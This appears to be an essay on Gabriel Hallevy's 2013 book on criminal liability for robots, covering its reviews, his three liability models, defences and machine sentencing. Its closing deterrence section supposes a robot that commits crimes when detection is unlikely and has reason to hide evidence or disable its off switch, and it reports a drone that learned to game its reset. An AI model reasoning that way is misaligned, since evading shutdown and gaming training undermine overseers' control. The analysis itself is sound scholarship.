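# Gabriel Hallevy's "When Robots Kill: Artificial Intelligence under Criminal Law" (2013)

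## The book, its structure and its reception

In *When Robots Kill: Artificial Intelligence under Criminal Law* (2013), Gabriel Hallevy argues that existing criminal law allows courts to convict and punish robots. He argues that a robot needs no sense of right and wrong to be convicted, because a criminal offence consists of a forbidden act and an accompanying state of mind, and a sufficiently capable machine can meet both requirements.

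Hallevy is professor of criminal law and criminal justice at Ono Academic College in Kiryat Ono, Israel. In 2012 he published *The Matrix of Derivative Criminal Liability*, a theoretical work for specialists on people indirectly involved in an offence, such as accomplices. *When Robots Kill* followed a year later from Northeastern University Press in Boston, as a paperback of 244 pages, including 27 of bibliography. Project MUSE, an online library of scholarly publishing, carries the electronic edition. On the back cover, the publisher calls the book the first to develop standards for the criminal liability of AI. In the preface to his subsequent treatise, *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), Hallevy describes *When Robots Kill* as an academic book that was also an attempt to reach a wider public.

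### What a prosecutor has to prove

The argument depends on a few basic distinctions in criminal law. An offence normally has an external element (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*). The external element covers the conduct, circumstances and results that the definition of the offence requires. A failure to act can count as conduct if there was a duty to act, as Kingston (2018) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, a short guide to Hallevy's ideas for readers in computing. The mental element is the state of mind that the offence requires, and some offences require much more than others.

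Suppose a car doing 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone kills a man on a pedestrian crossing. The external facts stay the same throughout: someone drove, the road had a speed limit, a living person was on the crossing, and the collision killed him.

If the driver recognised the man and steered at him, the driver acted with intent and the charge is murder. If the driver saw him, knew a collision might follow, and kept going in the hope that he would jump clear, many legal systems treat the driver as reckless and convict of a lesser killing, such as manslaughter. If the driver was reading a message and never noticed the crossing, the fault is negligence, which means being unaware of a fact that one was able to notice and that a reasonable person would have noticed. Where causing death by negligence is a crime, the penalty is usually lighter.

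Speeding is a separate offence, which Kingston gives as an example of strict liability, meaning liability without full proof of intent or negligence. A driver who sincerely believed the car was doing 28 is as guilty of speeding as the one who steered at the man. Legal systems differ on whether they accept excuses such as a faulty speedometer.

Prosecutors and juries routinely infer these states of mind in human drivers. The differences between them matter more when the driver is a machine. To prove that a robot intended a death, a prosecutor would first need to explain what it means for a robot to intend something. If the prosecutor had to prove only that the robot broke a speed limit, a radar reading could provide most of the evidence.

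### The six chapters

Hallevy arranges the middle chapters by these gradations, starting with the most demanding. The opening chapter covers the offender, and the two closing chapters cover what happens once a prosecutor has established the elements of the offence.

The opening chapter, "The emergence of machina sapiens criminalis", takes its title from Hallevy's name for a thinking machine that can commit offences, and deals with whether such an offender could exist. In *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, a review of the book, Charney summarises the argument that engineers may never reproduce the whole human mind, but a machine that acts under its own agency, and not merely as somebody's tool, can still be an offender. Hallevy writes, "Criminal liability does not require that offenders possess all human capabilities, only some."

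Chapter two, on intentional offences, addresses the hardest question, whether a machine can have the awareness and will that a crime such as murder requires. According to Charney, Hallevy thinks that machines of very different ability can perform the external element of a crime, but only the more advanced ones process enough information to satisfy the mental element.

The third chapter covers negligence, and so whether a court could blame a machine for failing to notice something. The fourth covers strict liability and how little a prosecutor might have to show. Charney reports that Hallevy requires the offender to be at least capable of awareness in both chapters, even for strict liability. A car with no sensors, for example, could not negligently fail to see a pedestrian. Kingston applies Hallevy's reasoning on strict liability to self-driving cars and concludes that if one exceeded the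 speed limit, the law might well hold the program driving it guilty of speeding.

Chapter five discusses whether general defences, such as self-defence and insanity, could protect a machine from conviction as they do a person, even when it meets every requirement of an offence. Chapter six, "Sentencing AI", covers how a court could sentence a guilty machine, given that prison and fines presuppose an offender who has liberty and money.

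All six chapters are about the machine. None of their titles mentions a programmer, an owner or a manufacturer, so the publisher's description of the book is a little surprising.

### From the 2010 articles to the 2015 treatise

The back cover advertises a theory of criminal liability "that covers the manufacturer, programmer, user, and all other entities involved", and refers to AI software as well as robots. In the preface to his later treatise, Hallevy gives the 2013 book a much narrower scope: only tangible robots running AI software, only homicide, and only offences that the robot itself commits. It left out derivative liability, the subject of his 2012 book and the branch of criminal law that would most obviously connect a programmer to a robot's actions.

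Neither description fits perfectly. The chapters follow the mental elements, which apply to theft as much as to killing, and the book contains proposals for robots convicted of offences less serious than murder. In the sentences that reviewers quote, Hallevy also writes in general terms, of "an AI entity" and of liability "whenever an offense is committed". Homicide by robots probably supplied the book's focus and its title, but its reasoning applies more widely. Hallevy wrote the preface to introduce a second book on the same subject, from a different publisher, and so had some reason to stress how much the first had left undone.

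Both books started from articles that Hallevy published in the United States and Australia in 2010. The best known, *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), appeared in the Akron Intellectual Property Journal. In it, Hallevy asks whether growing intelligence makes AI entities subject to legal control like any other legal entity, and proposes three models of liability: a person uses the machine as an innocent instrument, a person is liable for a machine's unplanned but foreseeable offence, or the machine is itself the offender. In another article, *I, Robot – I, Criminal*, Hallevy traces people's fear of AI robots to the belief that robots are not subject to the law, and to criminal law in particular. Hallevy makes a similar point in the book, writing that people lose confidence when some group among them is not subject to criminal law, since its members have no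 incentive to obey it.

Hallevy says each article drew dozens of comments. He calls *When Robots Kill* the "first generalization" of the idea. The treatise generalized it fully, extending the theory to every kind of advanced AI system, including those still being planned, to every type of offence, and to accomplices and instruments as well as perpetrators. The treatise also has a separate chapter on the external element, which the 2013 book covers in its chapters on the mental elements.

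Its preface is more guarded than the 2013 book as reviewers report it. Hallevy writes that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on technological systems, "at least yet", but that "this odd consequence is inevitable" unless lawmakers change the basic definitions of criminal law. This is a conditional claim about where existing rules lead, so someone who thinks robot trials are absurd could accept it and conclude that the definitions need changing.

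### Press coverage and reviews

The book drew attention before it was published, when Neyfakh (2013) introduced Hallevy to Boston Globe readers in *Should we put robots on trial?* on 1 March 2013. The feature covers an emerging field and presents Hallevy as its most radical voice. Neyfakh reports the view that awareness involves only absorbing facts about the world and processing them accurately, and that by this standard robots have been sophisticated enough for criminal liability since the 1980s.

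Neyfakh then turns to people who doubt that machines have reached that point. Samir Chopra, a philosopher at Brooklyn College, told him that autonomy is a spectrum from a rock to a rational adult human. Chopra preferred to treat trading programs as legal agents of the companies that run them, much as a bus driver shares responsibility with an employer. Neyfakh ends up curious and fairly open to the idea. He concedes that it may "seem nutty", but points out that medieval courts tried animals and modern ones try corporations, and suggests that the list of responsible parties may grow again.

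Dylan Matthews interviewed Hallevy for the Washington Post. The long extract in Afflictor's *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective* is almost entirely Hallevy talking about criminal sentences, with a preference for community service over prison, and contains no judgement of the book. In the treatise's preface, Hallevy says that "reviews" appeared in the Washington Post, the Boston Globe and the Chronicle Review, the ideas magazine of the Chronicle of Higher Education. The Post piece was an interview and the Globe piece was a feature, so the Chronicle Review's inclusion shows that the magazine noticed the book, but is little evidence of what anyone there thought of it.

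Greg Beato's 2015 column in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Roombas in the Big House?*, is the most favourable response to the book. Hot Air's *When robots break the law* (2015) had published an extract from it by 19 March. Beato starts with Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan whom a storage robot struck and killed in 1979. A jury ordered the robot's maker, Litton Industries, to pay the family $10 million, and nobody considered charging the robot. His newer example is a shopping bot that two Swiss artists gave $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on a darknet market. It bought ten ecstasy pills. Beato asks who besides the bot could be guilty if the artists were not guilty under local law.

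He finds Hallevy's approach compelling because it neither bans technology in advance nor requires new law, which naturally appeals to him as a libertarian. But he doubts that convicted machines would be easy to punish. At one point he also wrongly equates negligence with failure to act. Failure to act belongs to the external element of an offence, while negligence belongs to the mental element and can accompany an action, such as careless driving.

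Charney's review, published in the University of Toronto Faculty of Law Review in 2015, is the most searching of the reviews. She credits Hallevy with being the first to set out how existing criminal law could apply to AI, but notes that others had raised the underlying issues years earlier. Her overall judgement is mixed because she finds that the threshold at which a machine could be guilty is ill-defined and that the machines of the day fell well short of it.

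Two other assessments mainly concern the treatise. Brad Reid, in Computing Reviews in April 2015, called it pioneering and expected people to regard it as foundational. The lawyer Norm Pattis, in *AI and the Criminal Law* on Pattis Blog, found its prose so confusing that he wondered whether a machine had written it, but still recommended it because "there is nowhere else to go". Pattis had read *When Robots Kill* a few years earlier. He classes it as a book for general readers and says that it left him wanting "something more systematic". He thinks both books have the same thesis, that the general concepts of criminal law can easily cover computers.

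### A legal vacuum, or adequate law?

Hallevy told the Globe that there is currently "a legal vacuum" and that "we do not know how to treat these creatures." This is hard to reconcile with his argument in the book, as quoted by Beato, that "the current criminal law is adequate to cope with AI technology."

Perhaps Hallevy means that the law is adequate for robots but lacks rules for their makers. Neyfakh reports that in the book Hallevy thinks lawmakers would have to revise the law radically before courts could hold manufacturers criminally liable for what their robots do. But this reading fits the quotation badly, since the "creatures" nobody knows how to treat are plainly the robots.

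A better reading separates rules from practice. The definition of an offence can be broad enough to cover a machine even though no prosecutor has ever charged one and no judge has ruled on the point. It is then consistent to say that the rules suffice and that nobody yet knows what to do with a robot. The conditional claim in the treatise's preface supports this reading, because "adequate" there can only mean that the existing definitions cover machines. The claim leaves open whether it would be wise to use them.

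Even so, "vacuum" was a poor word for a gap in practice. Such gaps are common in law, and courts fill them by applying old rules to new facts, as Hallevy recommends. The loose wording also affected how people understood him. Neyfakh placed him among specialists who think the legal system "woefully unprepared", while Beato, two years later, admired him for showing that it might be prepared already.

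### The book or the article?

The book prompted journalists to write about robot defendants, and later coverage used it to introduce Hallevy. Axios' *A brave new world* (2018) calls him a professor "who wrote a book about AI and criminal negligence", though only one of its six chapters is about negligence. Axios also interviewed Kingston, who had summarised Hallevy's theory in a paper that year, so the reporter may have learned of the idea from him. Some scholars also cite the book. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, name it among the few exceptions to a general neglect of AI and criminal liability, and *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public's wish to punish AI, lists both the book and the Akron article.

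Scholars who argue with Hallevy in detail mostly argue about his three models, which date from 2010. Kingston's summary follows them, and a Nigerian journal published an article against them, *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability*. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, a 2021 Bar News article for barristers in New South Wales, bases its account of the models on "Virtual Criminal Responsibility", one of Hallevy's 2010 articles, and ranks that article among the more influential works in the area. Recent papers still cite the 2010 articles. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) lists the Akron piece, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists "Virtual Criminal Responsibility".

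The articles also spread further than the book through translation. Hallevy (2019), in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, mentions translations into Chinese and Turkish, and Sofia University published a Bulgarian version of the Akron article. Hallevy names *When Robots Kill* as one of the works the 2019 paper is based on, but he chose to restate the three models for a new audience.

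On this evidence, the book did more than the articles to bring the idea to newspaper readers, but the articles did more to give lawyers a scheme they could apply or attack. Citations are a rough guide, because a short article is easier to cite than a book and usually cheaper to obtain. Even the book's most memorable coinage, "machina sapiens criminalis", reached the Sydney Bar News piece indirectly. The piece uses the phrase as its title but cites a 2020 article by Nora Osmani, who took it from the 2015 treatise.

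## When a machine would count as guilty

Hallevy's case for machine guilt is short enough to set out as a list:

1. An offender is guilty if it satisfies the external and mental elements in the definition of the offence. Nothing else matters.
2. The mental element rests on awareness, which means taking in facts through senses or sensors and processing them into a usable picture.
3. Some machines do this and, by Hallevy's account, have done so since the 1980s.
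4. An offender needs neither evil motives nor a grasp of right and wrong.
5. So a machine of this kind can be guilty.

Hallevy (2010), in *I, Robot – I, Criminal*, illustrates the first premise with two animals. A spider's bite is not a crime because, as far as anyone knows, a spider cannot form a mental element. For the same reason, a parrot that repeats a defamatory sentence does not commit libel. But if a robot satisfied both elements, Hallevy sees "presumptively nothing to prevent criminal liability."

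On the fourth premise, Hallevy told Neyfakh that "evil is not required", only awareness. The 2010 article adds that few offences require feelings such as hatred or jealousy. He concedes that a robot without feelings perhaps could not commit the few that do, such as hate crimes.

### The death at Akashi

Hallevy can test this on a real death, which opens his Akron article. On 4 July 1981 an industrial robot killed Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. According to Hallevy's opening paragraph, reprinted on the blog Bakadesuyo, the robot "erroneously identified the employee as a threat to its mission", calculated that the most efficient remedy was to push him into an adjacent machine, did so, and went back to work. The book tells the story in almost the same words, based on the quotations in Hale (2024), *The First Person Ever Killed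 By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago*.

If this account were accurate, the prosecutor's hardest work would be over, because the stated facts already include awareness and intent. The robot perceives a man, classifies him, compares ways of removing him and picks one.

In independent accounts, the robot does not judge anyone. Hale reports that Urada leapt over a safety fence to check a malfunctioning robot and apparently switched it on by accident. Zyga (2009) writes in *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* that, in his haste, he failed to turn it off completely. Press reports differed on whether the arm crushed or stabbed him. Opening the fence would have cut the power, which is why jumping it was so dangerous. His colleagues did not know how to stop the machine. Labour inspectors blamed weak regulation of the robots and the workers' unfamiliarity with them, and the plant put man-high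 fences around its other two robots. The International Labour Organization later cited the accident when it warned that most robot mishaps came from human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*.

The source of the "threat" is unclear. In a footnote preserved in the Turkish translation of his article, Hallevy attributes his facts to a 2009 paper by Weng, Chen and Sun on robot safety. Zyga's article, which Weng lists as press coverage, doesn't mention a threat. Someone may have confused two deaths, though this is only a guess. Hale says that the machine that killed Robert Williams at Ford in 1979 had mistaken him for an object it needed to move.

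The technology also counts against the story. *The Kawasaki Robot Story* (2024), Kawasaki Robotics' own history, describes the original industrial robot as a "teaching and playback" machine, which repeats a series of movements that a person has taught it. Such a robot has no representation of a man in its way or of a mission he might threaten. Hallevy's version is almost certainly false, and he should not have carried it over into the book.

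### Must the act be willed?

Hallevy thinks a machine can easily satisfy the external element of a crime. If a robot moves its hydraulic arm and hits a bystander, he counts that as the act an assault requires. He says in his 2015 treatise that even the simplest machines can perform an act, as Giannini explains in the doctoral dissertation *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. He treats conduct as a cause if the result would not have happened without it. By these standards, the Akashi robot acted and caused a death. But Urada's jump over the fence was also a cause by this test, so meeting the test does little to establish blame.

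Giannini points out that most Western criminal law requires conduct to be willed. If a man's arm strikes somebody during a seizure, many courts would find no criminal act, without considering what he intended. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, requires a voluntary act for guilt. In the treatise, Hallevy dismisses the idea as a "mongrel requirement" from the past.

Hallevy's best reply is that will belongs to the mental element, so a court gains nothing by testing for it again as part of the act. That works for murder, where the prosecutor has to prove intent anyway, but less well for speeding, which usually requires no proof of intent. A driver who speeds during a seizure could no longer argue that he did not act, and would have to rely on a defence instead.

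Giannini suggests that courts might instead stretch the idea of willed conduct to fit machines, as some legal systems have done for corporations. Either approach would change a doctrine that most Western systems accept. This weakens Hallevy's claim to be applying existing law, because in those systems will is one of the elements that a court must check under his first premise.

### A guard that never sleeps

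In the 2010 article, Hallevy defines knowledge, which he treats as identical to awareness, as "sensory reception of factual data and the understanding of that data". Cameras and microphones receive the data, and a processor analyses it in a way that he says parallels human understanding.

The 2015 treatise has the same two steps. Giannini describes the example it uses to illustrate them, a robot guard that scans its surroundings and detects a movement or a sound. The robot asks who is there, then compares the answer, the voice and the face with those in its memory. A human guard does much the same but may fall asleep. Hallevy concludes that machines can satisfy the awareness requirement better than people.

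A critic would object to the word "understanding", because matching a face to a stored face may involve no understanding that a person is standing there. Hallevy could reply that courts cannot observe a human guard's awareness directly either, so they infer it from what the guard noticed and did. That reply is fair for guarding, but to convict the robot of murder, a court would also need evidence that it registered the figure as a living person whom its next action could kill. Matching faces and voices is not evidence of that.

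Charney's complaint that the threshold is ill-defined bears on the third premise. Hallevy calls the machines that qualify "strong AI" but leaves readers to piece together a definition. She also finds that he credits the robots of the time with qualities they lacked. His account of Akashi has this fault, and so does a passage in the 2010 article about an IBM algorithm with "the thinking capabilities of a cat", for which he cites the website Unexplainable.net.

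The same article lists five attributes of an intelligent entity: communication, knowledge of itself, knowledge of the world, goal-driven behaviour and creativity. Creativity here means only trying something else when one approach fails, as when an AI robot that hits a window tries the door, while a fly keeps bumping into the pane. The list cannot be the missing threshold, because Hallevy goes on to say that creativity is irrelevant to guilt.

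Hallevy's better answer to Charney is that the law needs no general threshold. Giannini reports that Hallevy asks only that a machine's capabilities match what the offence requires. Courts could decide this case by case, much as they do with people of limited capacity. But this answer does not show that machines qualified in the 1980s. For that, Hallevy would need a particular machine that met the requirements of a particular offence, and the Akashi robot is a poor candidate.

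### From probability to intent

Hallevy distinguishes awareness, which concerns facts, from intent, which can concern something that never happens, so a person can intend to become an elephant but cannot be aware of being one. Since nobody can observe an intention directly, he relies on the foreseeability rule, which presumes that people intend a result if they act knowingly and foresee that result as very probable. A program can calculate that a move will very probably win a chess game. If it can also calculate that a movement will very probably kill someone, and acts on that assessment, Hallevy thinks the presumption applies to it too.

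A much more capable robot at Akashi might have cameras and software that compares plans. In this hypothetical case, with invented figures, the software detects a man in the arm's path. Stopping the arm would lose ten minutes of production and leave the man with a 0.1% chance of dying. Completing the swing would lose no production but leave him with a 96% chance of dying. The robot completes the swing and the man dies.

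On Hallevy's account, the robot was aware of the man and of its own movement, and rated his death as very probable. A court would therefore presume that it intended to kill him, even though the software's goal was to save ten minutes. If it had estimated the probability of his death at 3%, the presumption would fail, although courts in many legal systems would still consider recklessness. If the software had never detected the man, it could not have foreseen his death, and the prosecutor would have to rely on negligence or strict liability.

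The rule is easier to justify for people. Jurors know that people have wills, so when a driver carries on despite being almost certain of killing someone, they can reasonably assume that the driver accepted the death. A presumption about what a robot willed cannot settle whether it has a will, which is the question in dispute.

Hallevy could rely on his 2010 article, where he defines specific intent as having a purpose or aim that something will happen, and says that a programmer can give a robot such a purpose. This argument fits a robot built to kill better than one built to save time. He might do better to drop intent. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who is aware that death is practically certain kills knowingly, and a knowing killing is murder whether or not the killer wanted the death. In states that follow the code, he would need to show only awareness.

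### Failing to notice

Negligence might seem a strange charge against a machine, since it consists of not being aware of something. In the treatise, as Giannini summarises it, Hallevy reduces it to three questions, which a court would answer with help from a computer scientist:

- Was the system unaware of the fact?
- Does it have the general capability to become aware of such facts?
- Could a reasonable person have been aware of it?

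Hallevy's 2015 example is a medical system that learns from past cases to diagnose certain diseases. It misdiagnoses a patient, who receives the wrong treatment and dies. The system was unaware of the disease, though it routinely identifies such diseases. If a reasonable person could have identified this one, Hallevy would treat the system itself as guilty of negligent homicide.

The third question is looser than Hallevy's definition of negligence, which refers to what a reasonable person "could and should" have noticed, because it leaves out "should". With enough time and tests, a doctor could catch many missed diagnoses. A court would have to restore "should" and then decide whether to compare the system with a careful doctor or with a careful system that had learned from the same cases.

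The real Akashi robot fails the second question. It was unaware of Urada, but, as a playback machine, it had no general capability to notice anyone.

Even under strict liability, which looks like the prosecutor's best chance, Hallevy requires a capacity for awareness, as Charney reports. Suppose Japan had made it an offence to move a robot arm while a person was inside the fence, with no need to prove fault (another invented law). The arm moved while Urada was inside, but the robot in Hallevy's opening example lacked that capacity, so by his own tests it is not guilty of this or any other offence.

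### The people around the machine

Hallevy's first two models cover the people involved. The first, perpetration through another, applies when someone deliberately uses a machine to commit an offence. Hallevy imagines a programmer who writes software that makes a factory robot burn the factory down at night, and an owner who orders a servant-robot to assault intruders. The robot carries out the act, but the intent is the person's, so the robot is no more guilty than a burglar's screwdriver. This model suits older machines, or advanced ones whose abilities the person does not use. It does not suit cases where the machine decides to commit the offence based on its own accumulated experience.

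Natural probable consequence applies when nobody planned the offence that occurred, but the programmer or user should have foreseen it. In Hallevy's example, a programmer tells an autopilot to protect its mission and sets no limit on harming people. The human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back. The autopilot treats this as a threat to the mission and kills him, perhaps by cutting off his air. The programmer would be liable for negligent homicide, where that offence exists. The example closely resembles Hallevy's Akashi story, but here he presents it openly as a hypothetical.

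The model is much harsher on a programmer who was already planning a crime. If a programmer sends a robot to rob a bank and it kills someone who resists, Hallevy would convict the programmer of the killing as if it had been deliberate. He borrows this rule from the law on accomplices, which in some places holds people who join in one crime liable for another that foreseeably results from it.

Hallevy's works differ on when this model applies. In Giannini's reading, the treatise limits it to planned crimes that depart from the plan and leaves carelessness to the ordinary law of negligence. Yet Hallevy says in the treatise that the model may also apply to the programmer of the medical system, who planned no crime.

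Direct liability, the third model, applies when the machine itself satisfies the elements of an offense, typically by acting on its own experience or calculations. It can apply alongside the other models because Hallevy holds that criminal liability is "not to be divided, but rather, added". Convicting a robot would therefore not reduce its programmer's guilt. The programmer might also be a machine. Giannini imagines system X programming system Y to break into a computer. Y then intentionally uses the access to steal the victim's identity and commit frauds. Y would be directly liable for its own conduct, and X would be liable for that conduct under natural probable consequence.

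In the 2010 article, Hallevy says that a robot is an innocent agent if it acted "without knowing anything about the criminal prohibition". This is a problem for his whole scheme, because ignorance of the law does not normally excuse people and his first premise rules out requiring knowledge of the law. Although he did not write this, he probably meant ignorance of the facts that make an act criminal.

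Nobody used the robot at Akashi to kill Urada, and the robot itself was not an offender. That leaves possible carelessness by the people who programmed or ran it. The inspectors' findings about training would have made a negligence case against the plant's managers at least arguable, but a prosecutor could have brought that case without any theory about robots.

Giannini also repeats a complaint from D.J.J. Kim, whose law thesis covers killer robots, that the three models leave out hardware manufacturers. The omission might not have mattered in the Akashi case, since Kawasaki both built and used the robot, but it would have mattered at Ford, where Litton supplied the storage robot. *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy’s Models of Criminal Liability* concludes that the models, though novel, cannot settle the existing questions about the culpability of AI.

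### Why convict it?

Even if a machine satisfied every element of an offence, Ying Hu would still ask why it should be convicted. In *Robot Criminals* (2019), Hu also supports criminal liability for some robots. But, as Giannini reports, Hu cites pages 38 and 66 of *When Robots Kill* and objects that Hallevy neither describes in detail the robots he would convict nor explains why criminal law is the right tool. In Hu's view, Hallevy seems to assume that convicting robots needs little further justification because courts already convict corporations.

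Hu tries to supply what is missing by requiring that a robot be able to make non-trivial moral decisions and communicate them to humans, and that it be permitted to act without immediate human supervision. She argues that convicting such a robot would censure the wrong, and might ease the victims' distress and help to identify culpable people. She also points out that sometimes no human is sufficiently at fault to take the blame. That possibility troubles Giannini less. If the people behind a machine took the greatest possible care, she would treat the harm as bad luck and leave it to other branches of law, such as tort.

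Hu's requirements contradict Hallevy's fourth premise. Hallevy would count the invented robot with its 96% estimate as a murderer, but Hu would not consider it a candidate for guilt unless its software had weighed the man's life as a moral matter and could communicate its reasons. Her position is more persuasive if the point of a conviction is censure, because it makes little sense to condemn something that cannot take moral reasons into account.

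Hallevy's reply, in the 2010 article, is to ask why a robot that fulfils every element of an offence should be exempt. This appeal to consistency works only if robots and people are alike in the ways that matter, which Hu doubts. Hallevy also claims a social benefit, because evading liability becomes much harder if every entity involved in an offence is subject to criminal law. But the evaders worth worrying about are people, and his first two models can hold them liable without convicting a machine.

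Hallevy suggests a different answer in the preface to his 2015 treatise, where he claims only that liability is inevitable unless the definitions change. On a strict reading, Hu's question is beside the point, because Hallevy does not have to justify convictions that he admits may be undesirable.

The preface offers a reasonable defence of the treatise, but not of the earlier book. Neyfakh reports Hallevy as saying in 2013 that a fully autonomous machine "can and should" face criminal liability. Hu wanted him to defend the "should", and in the preface he answers her only by withdrawing it. "Inevitable" is also too strong. Even if legislators left every definition alone, prosecutors could decline to charge a robot, or a judge could rule that an offence written for a "person" does not cover one.

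## Defences and punishments for machines

If a robot went to trial, Hallevy would let its lawyers use the general defences available to people. Neyfakh reports that in the book Hallevy imagines courts finding a robot effectively insane or intoxicated, for instance because hackers had infected it with a virus, or accepting that it acted in self-defence.

In *Negative Fault Elements and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the chapter on defences in his 2015 treatise, Hallevy treats defences as a complement to the mental element. The mental element is what should be in the offender's mind during the offence, and the defences deal with what should not be there. So a court that looks for intent in a machine should also look for anything that would excuse the machine.

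### In defence of a robot guard

Suppose the robot guard from Hallevy's treatise breaks a cleaner's arm one night, and its lawyers argue that a virus made it classify her as an armed intruder. They would have to prove that the virus was in the system that night and that it changed the classification. This may be easier to prove than a human defendant's drunkenness, because an engineer could run the night's camera footage through an infected copy of the software and a clean one, and see whether only the infected copy outputs the command to strike.

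Courts often refuse to excuse people who got drunk deliberately, but a robot would seldom infect itself with malware. If the owner skipped a security update, the carelessness is the owner's. The hacker may be guilty of using the robot as an instrument.

Insanity is harder to apply to machines. Under the M'Naghten rules, which English courts and many American ones apply in some form, a disease of the mind must have left the defendant not knowing what he was doing or not knowing that it was wrong. Corrupted memory might stop a robot guard from registering what its arm was doing, but the robot would then lack the awareness required for intentional assault, and the charge would fail even without a defence.

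The other half of the rule, which concerns whether the defendant knew the act was wrong, is a bigger problem for Hallevy. He insists that an offender need not know right from wrong, and even a robot that works perfectly never knows that its act is wrong. Every robot would therefore be acquitted if the rule did not also require a disease. A court could drop the reference to wrongness, but that would change the law, which Hallevy says he is merely applying.

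A claim of self-defence would depend on whether the cleaner was attacking the guard and whether breaking her arm was necessary and proportionate. Hallevy seems to think these facts are the same whoever the defendant is. Pattis Blog quotes a sentence from the treatise about "immediate and actual danger" as an example of its bad prose. The sentence probably means that a danger is the same whoever faces it.

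But the force the law allows also depends on what is in danger. *The Challenges of Human Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, a survey chapter, lists as an open question whether robots could be victims of crime. If they cannot, a cleaner who hits the robot guard with a mop is damaging property, and most legal systems allow much less force in defence of property than of a person. The guard would have a stronger defence if it had struck her to protect a human colleague.

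The title of Charney's review raises automatism, the defence for someone whose body moves without conscious control. The nearest parallel for the guard is a motor fault that swings its arm after the software has sent a stop command, and a log of the commands could serve as proof.

An obvious defence for a military robot would be superior orders. Neyfakh's description of the book does not mention this defence, and the table of contents of Hallevy's treatise lists only two broad groups of defences, those concerning the offender and those concerning the offence. In military law, a soldier who commits a crime under orders may escape liability unless the order was manifestly unlawful. The robot's lawyers would have to show that somebody with authority gave the order and that it was not manifestly unlawful.

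A robot that carries out every order does not need the defence of superior orders, because under perpetration through another it is only the commander's instrument. The defence would matter for a robot able to refuse orders. But it would be unfair to blame such a robot for obeying unless it could recognise a manifestly unlawful order. That ability comes close to the understanding of right and wrong that Hallevy says no offender needs.

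### Translating a sentence

Hallevy told the Washington Post, in an interview that Afflictor quotes, how he would sentence a robot. He starts with what the penalty means for a person, then looks for the corresponding loss to a corporation, and then for the robot's equivalent.

Prison deprives a person of freedom. A corporation's freedom is its legal capacity to do business, so a court would carry out a six-year prison sentence by banning it from trading for six years, while its managers stayed free. Hallevy says a robot's freedom is to perform "its useful daily tasks", so a court would imprison it by banning it from those tasks.

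Hallevy doubts that this would work as well on robots as prison does on people, and suggests community service instead. If a robot he had hired to help with daily tasks committed an offence, it might spend the next few months helping in a library or cleaning the streets. The equivalent of the death penalty is switching the robot off. Neyfakh reports that Hallevy considers this in the book for robots that have murdered people, and describes it as "absolute shutdown under court order, with no option of reactivating the system again". For software, a court would also have to decide which copies to shut down.

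Hallevy calls the fine the most effective punishment for a corporation, but it is the hardest one to adapt to machines. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, point out that a robot has no property, or at least cannot be aware of having any, so its owner or a liability fund would have to pay. According to Giannini, the treatise nevertheless covers fines, along with probation and suspended imprisonment, and Hu would have an insurance fund pay the fines. By Hallevy's method, a court might look for something else of value that the robot can give up. The obvious candidate is its work, which would turn the fine into community service.

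The method seems to work smoothly only because the meaning of "freedom" changes partway through. Prisoners usually want to leave prison, but the hired robot may not want to do the dishes, even though the person who hired it wants them done. If the robot had to clean streets for months, that person or the robot's owner would lose its service during that time, while the robot might lose nothing.

Jerry Kaplan, writing in Fortune (2015), has a better basis for the comparison. He argues that people, corporations and intelligent machines all have goals, at least in the context of a crime, and that punishments relate to those goals. A judge who followed Kaplan would find out what the robot's software is designed to achieve and make that harder. A ban on housework would be a penalty if the software scores completed housework. Street cleaning might not be one if the software scores a clean street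 the same as a clean kitchen.

### Retribution, deterrence and retraining

Hallevy considers which of the four usual aims of punishment in criminal law make sense for a machine. Giannini reports that Hallevy rejects retribution and deterrence, though both may still be worth pursuing against the people involved in the offence. He accepts rehabilitation, which for a machine means refining its learning so that it makes better decisions. Incapacitation is his last resort, for systems that cannot change in this way.

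Hallevy had already accepted rehabilitation and incapacitation in the 2013 book. Beato's column in Reason describes reprogramming a robot that has not learned that an act is prohibited, and locking up or disabling one that reprogramming cannot fix. Beato also says fifty lashes would mean nothing to an unfeeling robot butler, but this appears to be his own remark, and he does not report Hallevy rejecting deterrence in the book.

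Yet Hallevy argues in the book that a group outside the criminal law has no incentive to obey it. Bringing robots under the law gives them an incentive only if the threat of punishment can influence what they do. If deterrence is useless against robots, as he holds in the treatise, this argument for convicting them fails.

Hallevy may have given up on deterrence too soon. The AI scientist Steve Omohundro asked Neyfakh's readers to imagine being a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. It judges every action by whether it leads to more and better chess. If someone unplugs it, it can't play any more chess, so a robot that knows killing leads to shutdown has a reason not to kill, even without fear or shame. Omohundro thinks human laws work in much the same way, except that people write them in human language instead of code.

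The argument is sound but incomplete, because the same reasoning can favour crime. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot expects to play 10,000 more games and that an illegal act would add another 100. If detection means immediate and permanent shutdown, the act is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below about 1%. A robot that could hide the evidence or disable its off switch would also have a reason to do so. Human criminals hide evidence too, but many people would refuse to kill even if they were sure of getting away with it, and Hallevy does not require a machine to have any such scruple to count as an offender.

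A judge also cannot assume that a machine will treat being switched off as a loss. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes a drone that engineers were training to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they turned it off and carried it back in. The drone's algorithm learned that, near the edge, the best way to reach the middle was to leave the circle. Permanent shutdown would not have had this effect, since nobody would have carried the drone back. But the example supports Lemley and Casey's point that a sanction deters a robot only if the robot's algorithm includes it when calculating risk and reward. Engineers who can program a robot to take account of a sanction could often program in the prohibition itself, which would be simpler.

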